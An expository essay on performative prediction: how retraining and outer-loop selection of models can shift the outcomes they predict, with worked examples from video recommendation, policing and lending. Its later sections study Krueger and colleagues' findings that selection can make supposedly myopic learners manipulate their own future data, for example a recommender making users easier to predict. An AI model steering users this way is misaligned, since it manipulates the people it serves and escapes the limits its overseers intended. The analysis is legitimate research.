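# Whether selection without an objective counts as goal-directed steering

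## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced?

A predictive model estimates an outcome that nobody has yet observed, such as whether a borrower will repay, how long a drive will take, or whether a viewer will finish a video. Standard machine learning assumes that the estimate does not affect the outcome. Predictions about people often break that assumption, because people and institutions act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performativity is the effect of a deployed prediction on the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an act instead of describing one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*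 (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that invalidated the forecast.

Operators of predictive models usually handle changing data by retraining the model on new records and redeploying it. If the earlier model helped produce those records, repeated retraining can move outcomes away from where they would otherwise have been, even though nobody gave the model that aim. Whether this movement counts as goal-directed steering depends partly on how retraining works and partly on what a goal is.

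### Predicted watch time

Short-video platforms, for example, predict how long people will watch each video. One reason, according to *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), is that videos start playing without a click, so clicks reveal little about what viewers like. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses these platforms to illustrate performativity. The platform gives more prominence to videos for which it predicts a long watch time, and that prominence increases the time people spend watching them. In Hardt's model, the average watch time is the sum of a part that reflects something like the video's quality and a part proportional to the prediction.

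People who build these systems know that prediction errors can affect what viewers are shown. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the short-video company Kuaishou, warn in *DADF* that a video whose watch time the model overestimates may get too much exposure, while an underestimated one may never reach the people who would have watched it through. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, had already listed selection biases in user feedback among the difficulties of ranking videos on a large platform. These biases arise because viewers can respond only to what the system shows them.

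The platform deploys a model, records what viewers do under it, trains the next model on those records and deploys that one. This cycle is the retraining loop, and each round of fitting within it, which takes the data as given, is an inner step. Retraining differs from personalisation, the quicker adjustment that a viewer notices within a session. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that differences in watch time of between 3 and 60 seconds produced large and lasting changes in what YouTube Shorts recommended next. A system can respond in this way to a viewer's history without changing its parameters, whereas retraining changes the parameters for every viewer.

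A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high estimate can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts readmission, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. Both models are then retrained on the outcomes they altered.

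An outcome shift is any change in outcomes that deploying a model causes. Steering is an outcome shift that occurs because of what it achieves for some score or goal. If a video gains viewers because a platform's model ranked it first, that is an outcome shift. Whether it is also steering depends on why that model is the one in use.

### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, and an outcome Y takes the value 1 or 0. The chance of Y = 1 is

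1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ measures the link between feature and outcome that exists regardless of the prediction, and ε measures how strongly the prediction feeds back into the outcome. The model has a single parameter, θ, and its prediction is 1/2 + θX. The loss is the squared error, (Y − 1/2 − θX)². For video, X = +1 could mark a kind of clip that people like slightly more than the rest, Y = 1 could mean that the viewer finished it, and ε would measure how much a prominent place on the screen adds.

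Perdomo and colleagues require μ to be between 0 and 1/2 and ε to be less than 1/2 − μ. The values μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 satisfy both conditions. If the platform didn't use its own predictions to arrange the screen, ε would be zero, the chance of Y = 1 at X = +1 would be 0.60, and the best model would have θ = 0.1.

Now let the predictions count. While a model with parameter θₜ is in use, the average of Y for a given X is 1/2 + (μ + εθₜ)X. Under squared error the best prediction is the average, so the inner step returns

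θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

Suppose the platform starts with θ = 0, a model that predicts 1/2 for every clip. The next four rounds give θ = 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and the chance at X = +1 climbs from 0.60 to 0.63, then 0.639, then 0.6417. The model approaches a stable point, which retraining leaves unchanged because it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Setting θ = μ + εθ gives this point as θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The chance at X = +1 is then 0.643, which is also what the model predicts. Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under conditions on the loss and on the strength of the influence.

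The model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is counted is a different one, the performative optimum. To find it, write the chance of Y = 1 as 1/2 + mX. The expected squared error of the prediction 1/2 + θX is then

1/4 − m² + (m − θ)².

The part 1/4 − m² is the noise of the coin, which no model can remove, and (m − θ)² is the penalty for predicting the wrong chance. The sum simplifies to 1/4 − 2mθ + θ². Since deployment sets m equal to μ + εθ, the loss of a deployed model is

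1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. The chance of Y = 1 at X = +1 is then 0.675.

| Case | θ | Predicted chance at X = +1 | Actual chance at X = +1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (ε = 0) | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Performative optimum | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

The optimum is badly calibrated, predicting 0.75 when the true chance is 0.675. It still has a lower loss than the stable point because the exaggerated prediction pushes the true chance further from 0.5, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This reduces the loss by more than the exaggeration adds. For clips with X = −1, the chance moves the other way, from 0.40 without influence to 0.357 at the stable point and 0.325 at the optimum. The chances for the two kinds of clip move further apart, although the loss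 has no term for the gap between them.

The most accurate model is sometimes one that makes more cautious predictions and disturbs the coin less. If ε is −0.3, so that predictions partly defeat themselves as traffic forecasts do, the stable point has θ = 0.077 and a chance of 0.577, while the optimum, where loss is lowest, has θ = 0.0625 and a chance of 0.581. In both cases the gain in accuracy comes from outcomes that are easier to predict.

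Inner steps alone will not move the platform from the stable point to the optimum. With ε = 0.3 again, the model with θ = 0.25 has a loss of 0.241 on the data collected at the stable point, against 0.230 for the model already in use, so the platform would reject it. Its loss would fall to 0.225 only after it was deployed and viewers had responded to it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can check stability by looking at a single model and the data it induces, but checking optimality requires comparing every possible model, each on its own data.

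Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same gap as two ways a model can predict well. It can fit present conditions, which they call learning, or push the data towards conditions that allow a lower loss, which they call steering. They use "steering" for any gain that comes from changing the data. In the stricter sense, the gain must also help explain why the model is in place, and their decomposition of the loss doesn't show whether it does. Accuracy after deployment doesn't show this either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, roughly meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

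The coin example leaves out memory, which matters for real viewers. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the environment in the basic framework reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. A real viewer's reaction can depend on what they have already watched, such as a year of one kind of clip.

### Three meanings of "without an objective"

On the narrowest reading, "without an objective" means that the loss contains no steering objective, a training target that explicitly rewards moving outcomes somewhere. Squared error rewards a prediction for matching Y, so plain retraining on the coin has no objective in this sense. It still moves the chance at X = +1 from 0.60 to 0.643. No step in the procedure compares outcomes with and without the influence, and the same code would run in the same way if ε were zero or negative.

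A platform can leave the loss unchanged and add a procedure that ranks whole models by how they performed after deployment. For example, it could deploy twenty copies of the coin model with slightly different values of θ, each to a separate group of viewers, without refitting any of them. After a month, it would replace the least accurate copies with slightly altered duplicates of the most accurate. A process that keeps, copies or replaces models in this way is an outer loop. This loop scores copies only on accuracy, but their influence on viewers affects that score, because a copy with θ near 0.25 makes its own viewers easier to predict. Repeated often enough, the procedure tends towards θ = 0.25, whereas plain retraining would have settled at 0.143. The groups need to be separate because, if all the copies shared one audience, more predictable viewers would benefit every copy and give none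 an advantage.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) centre their analysis on this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes auto-induced distributional shift. They call the incentive to exploit such a shift hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it even with ample capacity and training. They show in simulations that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the loss. The outer loop performs selection, which is optimisation that tries candidates and keeps the better ones. It is also disputed whether selection can pursue a goal as control can, where each action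 along a single path changes what comes next.

Selection may also happen without a scorer. Suppose that a company runs several recommenders and never compares them. Some drive away the viewers whose records they need and fall out of use for lack of traffic. Others happen to keep their viewers and remain in use. Years later, the surviving models all tend to keep viewers coming back, although nobody computed a score. This is mere persistence. The closest concept in the theory is the stable point, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as a situation where the data do not refute the model that generated them, and which they compare to an echo chamber. Persistence differs because it involves no minimisation, whereas every inner step on the way to a stable point minimises a loss.

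These readings test different parts of the definition of steering. Plain retraining uses a score, but the shift does not happen because of its effect on the score. When an outer loop selects models by accuracy, the shift helps explain which models survive. When models persist or disappear without being scored, the shift also helps explain which survive, but it is unclear whether survival can take the place of a goal.

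### Model, loop or organisation

If something did steer the coin, the candidates are the model, the loop and the organisation. The parameter θ belongs to the model, and the rule that turns one θ into the next, by refitting or by replacement, belongs to the loop. The strength ε belongs largely to the organisation, because the platform chose to give prominent places to the videos with high predictions and could choose otherwise.

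The model is the most direct candidate for what does the steering, since different values of θ produce different outcomes. But we can't tell from θ = 0.25 alone how it was set. A designer could have chosen it to drive the two kinds of clip apart, an outer loop that scored accuracy could have arrived at it, or someone could have typed it by mistake.

The case for attributing the steering to the retraining loop is that some of the movement depends on repeated retraining. A frozen model with θ = 0.1 moves the chance to 0.63 and leaves it there. Moving it further to 0.643 requires repeated refitting, and moving it to 0.675 requires something that compares deployed models. The case against is that a loop is a schedule and a few rules that somebody has to run.

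The organisation may have an aim that appears nowhere in the loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help them. The model is trained only to predict graduation, which the schools want to change. In a commercial example, Yang and colleagues tested a correction to a watch-time predictor in three online trials. It raised the average time spent per device by 0.649, 0.235 and 0.199 per cent, and the corrected versions then went out to all production traffic. The correction also reduced prediction error by 12.57 per cent. But time spent measures what viewers do, and a company that favours changes that raise it has a stake in the outcome that the predictor's loss does not express. The trials did not test whether retraining on the altered viewing records changed viewers' behaviour any further. An organisation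 may also cause a shift that nobody inside it intended or noticed, as a hospital might with its mortality model.

The choice of owner affects how to detect and correct the shift. If the shift belongs to the model, an auditor can look for it in the model's parameters and behaviour, and replacing the model should remove it. If it belongs to the loop, every model might pass that audit while the sequence of models keeps moving outcomes, and an engineer who added an outer loop to improve accuracy could change the result without changing the loss. A guarantee that each model is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the immediate score and ignores effects on later data, might then not extend to the process that chooses among the models. If the shift belongs to the organisation, the remedy may be to change the display rule, which sets ε, and the relevant measurement becomes what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner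 call performative power, which is how much a platform can change what its participants do.

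## Where does retraining alone take outcomes?

In the biased coin example, each round of retraining cut the model's distance from the stable point by 70%, so the model settled within a few rounds. Other retraining loops swing back and forth, grow without limit, or settle in a state that depends almost entirely on their starting data. The result depends on how strongly the model influences the data, how flexible the model is, and which outcomes reach the training set.

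### Weak influence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the model's influence is small relative to the curvature of the loss. They measure influence by a sensitivity, ε. If the parameters of two models lie a distance d apart, the data distributions that the models produce lie at most εd apart. The curvature, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. A further constant, which we can call L, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes. Retraining reaches a single stable point from any starting model if

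ε < γ/L.

If two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the data it produces, the two datasets differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most Lεd. The more sharply a loss curves, the less a change in slope moves its lowest point. With curvature γ, the lowest point moves by at most Lεd/γ, so the retrained models are at most that far apart. If Lε/γ is below 1, they are closer together than the originals, and further rounds bring them to the same point. With finite samples and a stricter limit on ε, the models very probably end up close to that point and stay there.

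Retraining can fail to settle if any part of the condition is missing. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A road behaves like this if it jams whenever an app shows it as clear. With each retraining, the predictions switch between 1 and 0, and this continues forever. A linear loss, which has no curvature, can produce a similar alternation however weakly predictions influence outcomes.

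The same paper proves that, if the loss is curved and does not change too fast with the data, the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum is at most proportional to ε/γ, where ε measures how strongly the model influences the data and γ measures how curved the loss is. A platform with weak influence can therefore end up close to the model that makes the best use of that influence, even though no retraining step optimised for it, so closeness to the optimum is not evidence that anything optimised the influence.

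### Strong influence

Hardt drops the requirement that influence be small. In his video example, the average watch time is αf* + βf, where f* is the clip's quality, α is its weight, f is the deployed prediction and β is the strength of the feedback. Hardt calls f* the stable signal because it does not depend on the model. The platform minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions and disappears when δ is zero.

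The recursion follows from fitting one clip at a time. Write m for the clip's average watch time under the current model. The inner step picks the prediction a that minimises (a − m)² + δa², and setting the derivative to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ). Since m = αf* + βfₜ, the next prediction is

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining converges from every starting model when that factor lies between −1 and 1.

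Hardt gives the example of a platform where display ranking accounts for 90 per cent of a click and item quality for 10 per cent. Setting α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0 gives a fixed point of 0.1f*/0.1 = f*. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 rounds cut it to about a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). The table shows this for two clips whose first predictions, in seconds, are badly wrong.

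| Round | Prediction for clip A (f* = 40) | Prediction for clip B (f* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 47.0 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 37.7 |
| 11 | 30.6 | 29.4 |
| 22 | 37.0 | 23.0 |

Clip A overtakes clip B in round 11. Viewers' behaviour changes along with the predictions because, without a penalty, each round's average watch time becomes the next round's prediction. People watch clip A for an average of 13 seconds under the first model and almost 40 in the end.

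This speed depends on discarding old data. Hardt calculates how much keeping old data slows convergence when language models train partly on text from earlier models. If one-tenth of each new batch is real text and the next model trains on that batch alone, 22 rounds again cut the error to a tenth of its starting value. If developers also keep every earlier batch, the error falls roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. The same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds, so a proof of convergence may be little help in predicting the outcome of any loop that people will actually run.

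With β = 1.2 and no penalty, each round multiplies the error by 1.2. Starting from zero, the predictions run 0.1f*, 0.22f*, 0.364f* and keep growing. The stable point is −0.5f*, where the clips would rank in reverse order of quality, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. A penalty of δ = 0.4 lowers the factor to 1.2/1.4, or about 0.857, and the predictions settle at 0.1f*/0.2 = 0.5f*. These predictions rank the clips in order of quality but are too low, because the average watch time at that point is 0.1f* + 1.2 × 0.5f* = 0.7f*.

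A platform that needs only the order can rescale its predictions instead of penalising large ones. In Hardt's normalised variant, the platform treats its predictions for all clips as one vector and divides it by its length before each deployment. The inner step then returns αf* + βzₜ, where zₜ is the rescaled vector. The feedback term βzₜ keeps the predictions' current direction, while the stable signal αf* turns them slightly towards f* every round. Since rescaling stops the feedback from building up, the angle to f* shrinks to zero for any positive β, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to f*. If f* also has length 1, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1, cutting that tangent to a tenth takes at most 29 rounds for β = 1.2 and at most 209 for β = 9.

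So far β has been the same for every clip. If some clips gain more from prominence than others, the stable point need not follow quality. Suppose α is still 0.1 and δ is still 0, but β is 0.5 for clip A and 0.9 for clip B. Clip A settles at 0.1 × 40/0.5 = 8 seconds and clip B at 0.1 × 20/0.1 = 20 seconds, so the worse clip ends up ahead.

The penalty also affects this order. With δ = 0.2, clip B still leads by 6.7 to 5.7, but with δ = 0.4, clip A leads by 4.4 to 4.0. An engineer who raised the penalty to steady the training would also change which clip viewers see first. Normalisation does not solve the problem in general, because Hardt's theorem for uneven feedback requires the feedback to leave the direction of f* unchanged, and values of β that differ between clips usually change that direction.

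### Patrols and crime records

Hardt's convergence results require part of the outcome to be independent of the model, the model to be flexible enough to fit each item separately, and every item to keep appearing in the data. Crime records can lack this independent part because police discover incidents where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analyse this case in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using an urn model of software that allocates patrols.

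The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area of a city, and the number of balls of each colour represents the incidents on record in that area. Each day the department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Drawing a ball corresponds to acting on the prediction, and adding one corresponds to retraining. The underlying crime rates never change.

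When the two rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends on the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With hundreds of balls, the split stays close to where it began, so an old imbalance in the records persists even though the areas have the same amount of crime.

When the rates differ even slightly, the urn model sends nearly all patrols to one area in the long run. If patrols discover an incident on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second area's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent, whereas a split in proportion to crime would give it 52.4 per cent. At any split, the second area's share of new records is slightly larger than its share of existing records, so its share keeps rising. The rise is very slow with rates this close. The second area's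 records must grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of the first area's records to the second's.

Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents (609) first with an area that had 379, then with one that had 7. In both cases the simulation sent every patrol to the area with 609. An allocation matching the crime rates would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols there in one pairing and 61.0 per cent in the other.

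Ensign and colleagues show that incidents reported by residents reduce the effect but don't remove it. These reports serve as Hardt's stable signal because they arrive regardless of where the patrols are. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if residents of each area also report incidents at those same daily rates, the second area's share settles at 53.6 per cent instead of 100. That is still above the 52.4 per cent that would match crime, because patrols still discover more incidents in the area they visit more. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that drops some discovered incidents before they enter the record, and drops more of them where patrols are more frequent. This changes the rule for collecting data but not the prediction rule.

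### Users who leave

A model can also change its data by driving people away. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Speakers with those accents become discouraged and stop using it, so the next model trains on fewer of their recordings and may make even more errors on their speech.

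In their model, the expected number of users in a group next round is the current number times a retention rate, plus new arrivals. The retention rate falls as the group's average loss rises, and each retrained model minimises the average loss over the people who remain. The mix of users matters here because one model with limited flexibility serves everyone. Hardt's platform could fit each clip separately, so the number of times a clip appeared did not affect the prediction for that clip.

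The simplest case in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper has two groups, with values −1 and +1, and a single estimate θ for both. The loss is the squared error, and a group with loss r keeps a fraction e⁻ʳ of its users. At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1 and keep about 37 per cent of their users, and retraining changes nothing. But if one group is slightly larger, the best estimate moves towards it, which lowers that group's loss and raises its retention. A small gap in size grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, in one round. This agrees with the paper's general test, under which a balanced arrangement is unstable if the effect of group shares on losses exceeds a threshold set by the retention function. Here the effect is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4. The estimate moves away from the middle until it matches the mean of one group.

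In a simulated classification task, two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 more every round. At first, one boundary classified both groups accurately. Random fluctuations then left slightly fewer users in one group, and retraining improved the fit for the other. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group. In repeated runs, accuracy for the smaller group usually dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. One of two equal groups will predictably lose out in this process, although chance determines which one.

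There is less evidence from real users. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 people to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. A live experiment would have cost too much, so they fed the answers into a simulation of later rounds. The study measured what people said after one session with a fixed model, so the long-run decline in users is an extrapolation.

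The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among all mixes of data close to the observed one. This gives more weight to badly predicted examples and needs no group labels. It kept the minority's accuracy at about 0.8 in the simulated classification task. In the autocomplete study, it raised minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Neither the new loss nor the old one contains a term for whether users stay or leave.

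People may also leave for reasons other than prediction errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models retention as depending on accuracy in tasks such as medical diagnosis, but on rejection rates in lending and hiring, where applicants stay if they are accepted. In lending and hiring, a group can therefore shrink even when the rejections are accurate.

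In the example with values −1 and +1, attrition also lowers the average loss, from 1 towards 0, as the badly served users leave and one group takes over. As with the coin, no inner step computes how this shift affected the loss, though someone who saw only the falling loss might conclude that the system had learned to get rid of those users.

### Outcomes known only for accepted cases

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) analyze a lender that sees every applicant's features, accepts those whose score reaches a threshold, and retrains only on the accepted applicants. They show that the missing repayment outcomes alone can take retraining as far from the stable point as the range of possible models allows.

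The proof uses a population in which everybody would repay. Nine-tenths of applicants have the feature x = −1 and one-tenth have x = +1. The model's score is θx, with θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants who score zero or more. No value of θ gives both kinds of applicant a high predicted chance of repaying. If the lender had outcomes for everyone, the best choice would be θ = 0, which accepts all applicants. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only those with x = +1. They all repay, so the largest available θ fits the records best, and one round of retraining moves the model to B. It stays there and keeps rejecting the other nine-tenths, who would also have repaid.

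The population in this example does not react to the model. As in the policing urn, the model affects only which facts enter the record. The result also depends on the starting point, because a lender that began at θ = 0 would see every outcome and stay at zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a loop can have more than one stable point even when it records everything.

Valdrighi and colleagues replace the missing outcomes with a worst case, based on limits for how likely each rejected applicant was to repay. They prove that if retraining with full information would converge, their method remains within a bounded distance of the convergence point. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants a round, their method came closer to that point after 400 rounds than any rival without access to all outcomes. Training on the last three rounds of accepted applicants did little better than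 training on the latest round alone, because the older records also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants.

To use the method, a lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. According to the paper, the lender cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. It needs expert knowledge or a sample of applicants accepted at random. A lender that accepts applicants at random adds a step in order to learn what it cannot observe under its usual decisions, and plain retraining has no such step.

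### "Seeks" and "converges to"

Someone who knew the feedback, the fitting rule and the starting data could calculate in advance how these loops move outcomes, though for the urn with equal crime rates they could calculate only the odds of each final split. None of the loops contains a step that evaluates the movement, and retraining follows the recursion even if the score gets worse. In the coin example, plain retraining would move a platform that started at the performative optimum back to the stable point, where the loss is higher.

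Hardt's title, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, suggests a more active process than the paper describes. He proves that predictions converge and concludes that repeated optimisation will "settle on" item quality. Perdomo and colleagues also use neutral language, calling retraining a "natural equilibrating dynamic".

There is a case for calling retraining goal-directed steering. Something that seeks a target tends to reach it from many starting points and to return after a disturbance, and retraining does both under Hardt's conditions. He proves that the effect of the starting model fades even when the feedback keeps changing, as long as the feedback stays below a fixed limit, so two platforms that began with opposite rankings would end up with nearly the same predictions.

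But a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature has the same properties, and in retraining they follow from a factor smaller than 1 in the recursion. The stable signal enters that recursion only as part of the data, and no step compares the current predictions with that signal. With β at 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit, and an engineer has to add the penalty or the rescaling that brings them back into line with f*. In the theorems, then, "seeks" means only "converges to", although whether this kind of convergence could count as having a goal depends on the test for goals. In the example with uneven feedback, a process that sought quality would have to correct for the extra viewing that clip B gains from its prominent place, but plain retraining fits that viewing like any other and keeps clip B on top.

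## What changes when models are kept or dropped by their results?

Plain retraining leaves the biased coin at its stable point, θ = 0.143. An outer loop that keeps the models with the lowest loss after deployment can move it towards the performative optimum, θ = 0.25, depending on whose viewers the platform uses to score the models.

### The coin under selection

Perdomo and colleagues do not consider selection, so the figures below are a calculation from their formulas, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 as before. When a model serves a group of viewers who never encounter another model's rankings, its expected loss is

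1/4 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ².

Suppose a platform starts at θ = 0.143. Each month it tests the current model and two others, one with θ higher by 0.01 and one with θ lower by 0.01, on separate groups. It refits none of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the first month the losses are 0.2305, 0.2296 and 0.2288, in order of rising θ, so the platform keeps the model with the highest θ. It does the same every month until θ reaches 0.253 after eleven months, where neither alternative has a lower loss. By then the chance of Y = 1 at X = +1 has risen from 0.643 to 0.676, although the platform has scored models only on squared error. If predictions are partly self-defeating, with ε = −0.3, the same procedure lowers θ from 0.077 towards 0.0625.

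Now suppose the platform pools the month's records from all three groups and scores every model on the pool. If θ̄ is the average parameter of the models in use, the pooled records have m = μ + εθ̄ whichever model the platform is scoring, so the winner is the one with θ closest to m. When the models are near θ = 0.253, m is 0.176, so the model with the lowest θ wins. Over successive months, θ returns to 0.143, where m equals θ. The models still influence viewers, but because they are all scored on the same records, that influence gives none of them an advantage. Perdomo and colleagues call a model's loss on data that another model produced the "decoupled performative risk."

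*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general reason why learners that work from shared records end up at the stable point. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss the best single model would have had on the same records. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner converges to performative stability. Because the comparison holds the records fixed, regret doesn't reflect any benefit from changing them.

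Real audiences fall between the two cases, because viewers in one group pass clips on to friends in another. Suppose that a share s of the feedback on each group comes from its own model and the rest from the average model. A model's loss on its own group is then 1/4 − 2mθ + θ², with m = μ + ε(sθ + (1 − s)θ̄). Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero, and then setting θ = θ̄, gives the point where selection comes to rest:

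θ = μ/(1 − (1 + s)ε).

The result is the stable point when s = 0 and the performative optimum when s = 1. It is 0.149 when s = 0.1 and 0.182 when s = 0.5. An engineer who tests models on more carefully isolated groups, which is usually good experimental practice, therefore moves the result towards the optimum.

Selection also needs a lot of data to detect differences this small. Separating θ = 0.143 from θ = 0.153 by two standard errors takes about 240,000 viewings per group, and separating 0.143 from 0.25 takes about 14,000. With much smaller groups, chance determines the outcome of most rounds.

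### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues tested in 2020 whether adding selection changes how learners use their influence on their own data. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the problem before. In their analysis, an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

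In the coin example, the incentive to exaggerate is always present, but it is hidden from plain retraining and revealed only when the platform scores each model on its own viewers. Even then, the platform may not act on the incentive if each model has few viewers. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret, because a learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive for lack of capacity, training or luck. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by building very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would act on any incentive revealed to it.

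Hiding a recommender's incentive to change its users' tastes does not forbid the change, which may still happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to giving the recommender an incentive to keep tastes fixed, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. They also do not regard every auto-induced shift as harmful, since a collision warning that works changes its own data by preventing crashes.

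### Two unit tests

The main outer loop in the experiments is population-based training, an existing method that trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of inner steps, called the interval, it measures each learner's performance and overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because the copies include learned parameters as well as settings, the procedure can directly spread a parameter value that shifts the data. Many other tuning methods can affect parameters only through the settings.

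In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both come from Gaussian distributions with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round, and a prediction of zero for it will be exactly right. Predicting just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by the first number's variance in the next. This reduces the total expected error over the two rounds if that variance is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

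The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The agent's reward depends on its actions in the current and previous rounds.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates receives a reward of 0 per round, and one that always defects receives −1/2. But whatever the agent did in the previous round, defecting adds 1/2 to the reward in the present one. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor (the weight on future rewards) to zero, so the learning rule counts only the present reward. A learner that is myopic in the intended sense should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

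Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, although the loss and rewards were the same. Failures were more common with larger populations (the prisoner's dilemma used 10, 100 or 1,000 agents) and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an agent that happens to do unusually well by acting against its immediate interest, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it. In these environments, ways to influence later data are easy to find and improve results, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in a commercial system.

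### Longer horizons and correlated actions

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the inner one. If it compares agents every ten rounds, an agent that has been cooperating has already benefited from its earlier cooperation when it is compared, even though the inner loop gave that benefit no weight. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent's parameters to maximise its total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

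This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. The second mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present policy and the state it inherits from its past. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to collect the reward for earlier cooperation. The outer loop compares total rewards without separating what the present action earned from what the previous one earned.

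Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and receive 0, and an outer loop that acts every round. One agent switches to defecting and receives 1/2, so the loop copies it over a second agent. In the next round, the copy receives 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector receives −1/2 because it had also defected the round before. If we continue the example with the reward table, both defectors soon receive −1/2 while the other three agents still receive 0, so the loop replaces the defectors with copies of the cooperators within a few rounds.

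Correlation between an agent's successive actions can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that each action has received and usually chooses the action with the higher average. They again set the discount to zero and made the agent act at random in 10 per cent of rounds. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection whichever action it took next, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly records the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) and for defecting after defection (−1/2), so cooperating can have the higher average.

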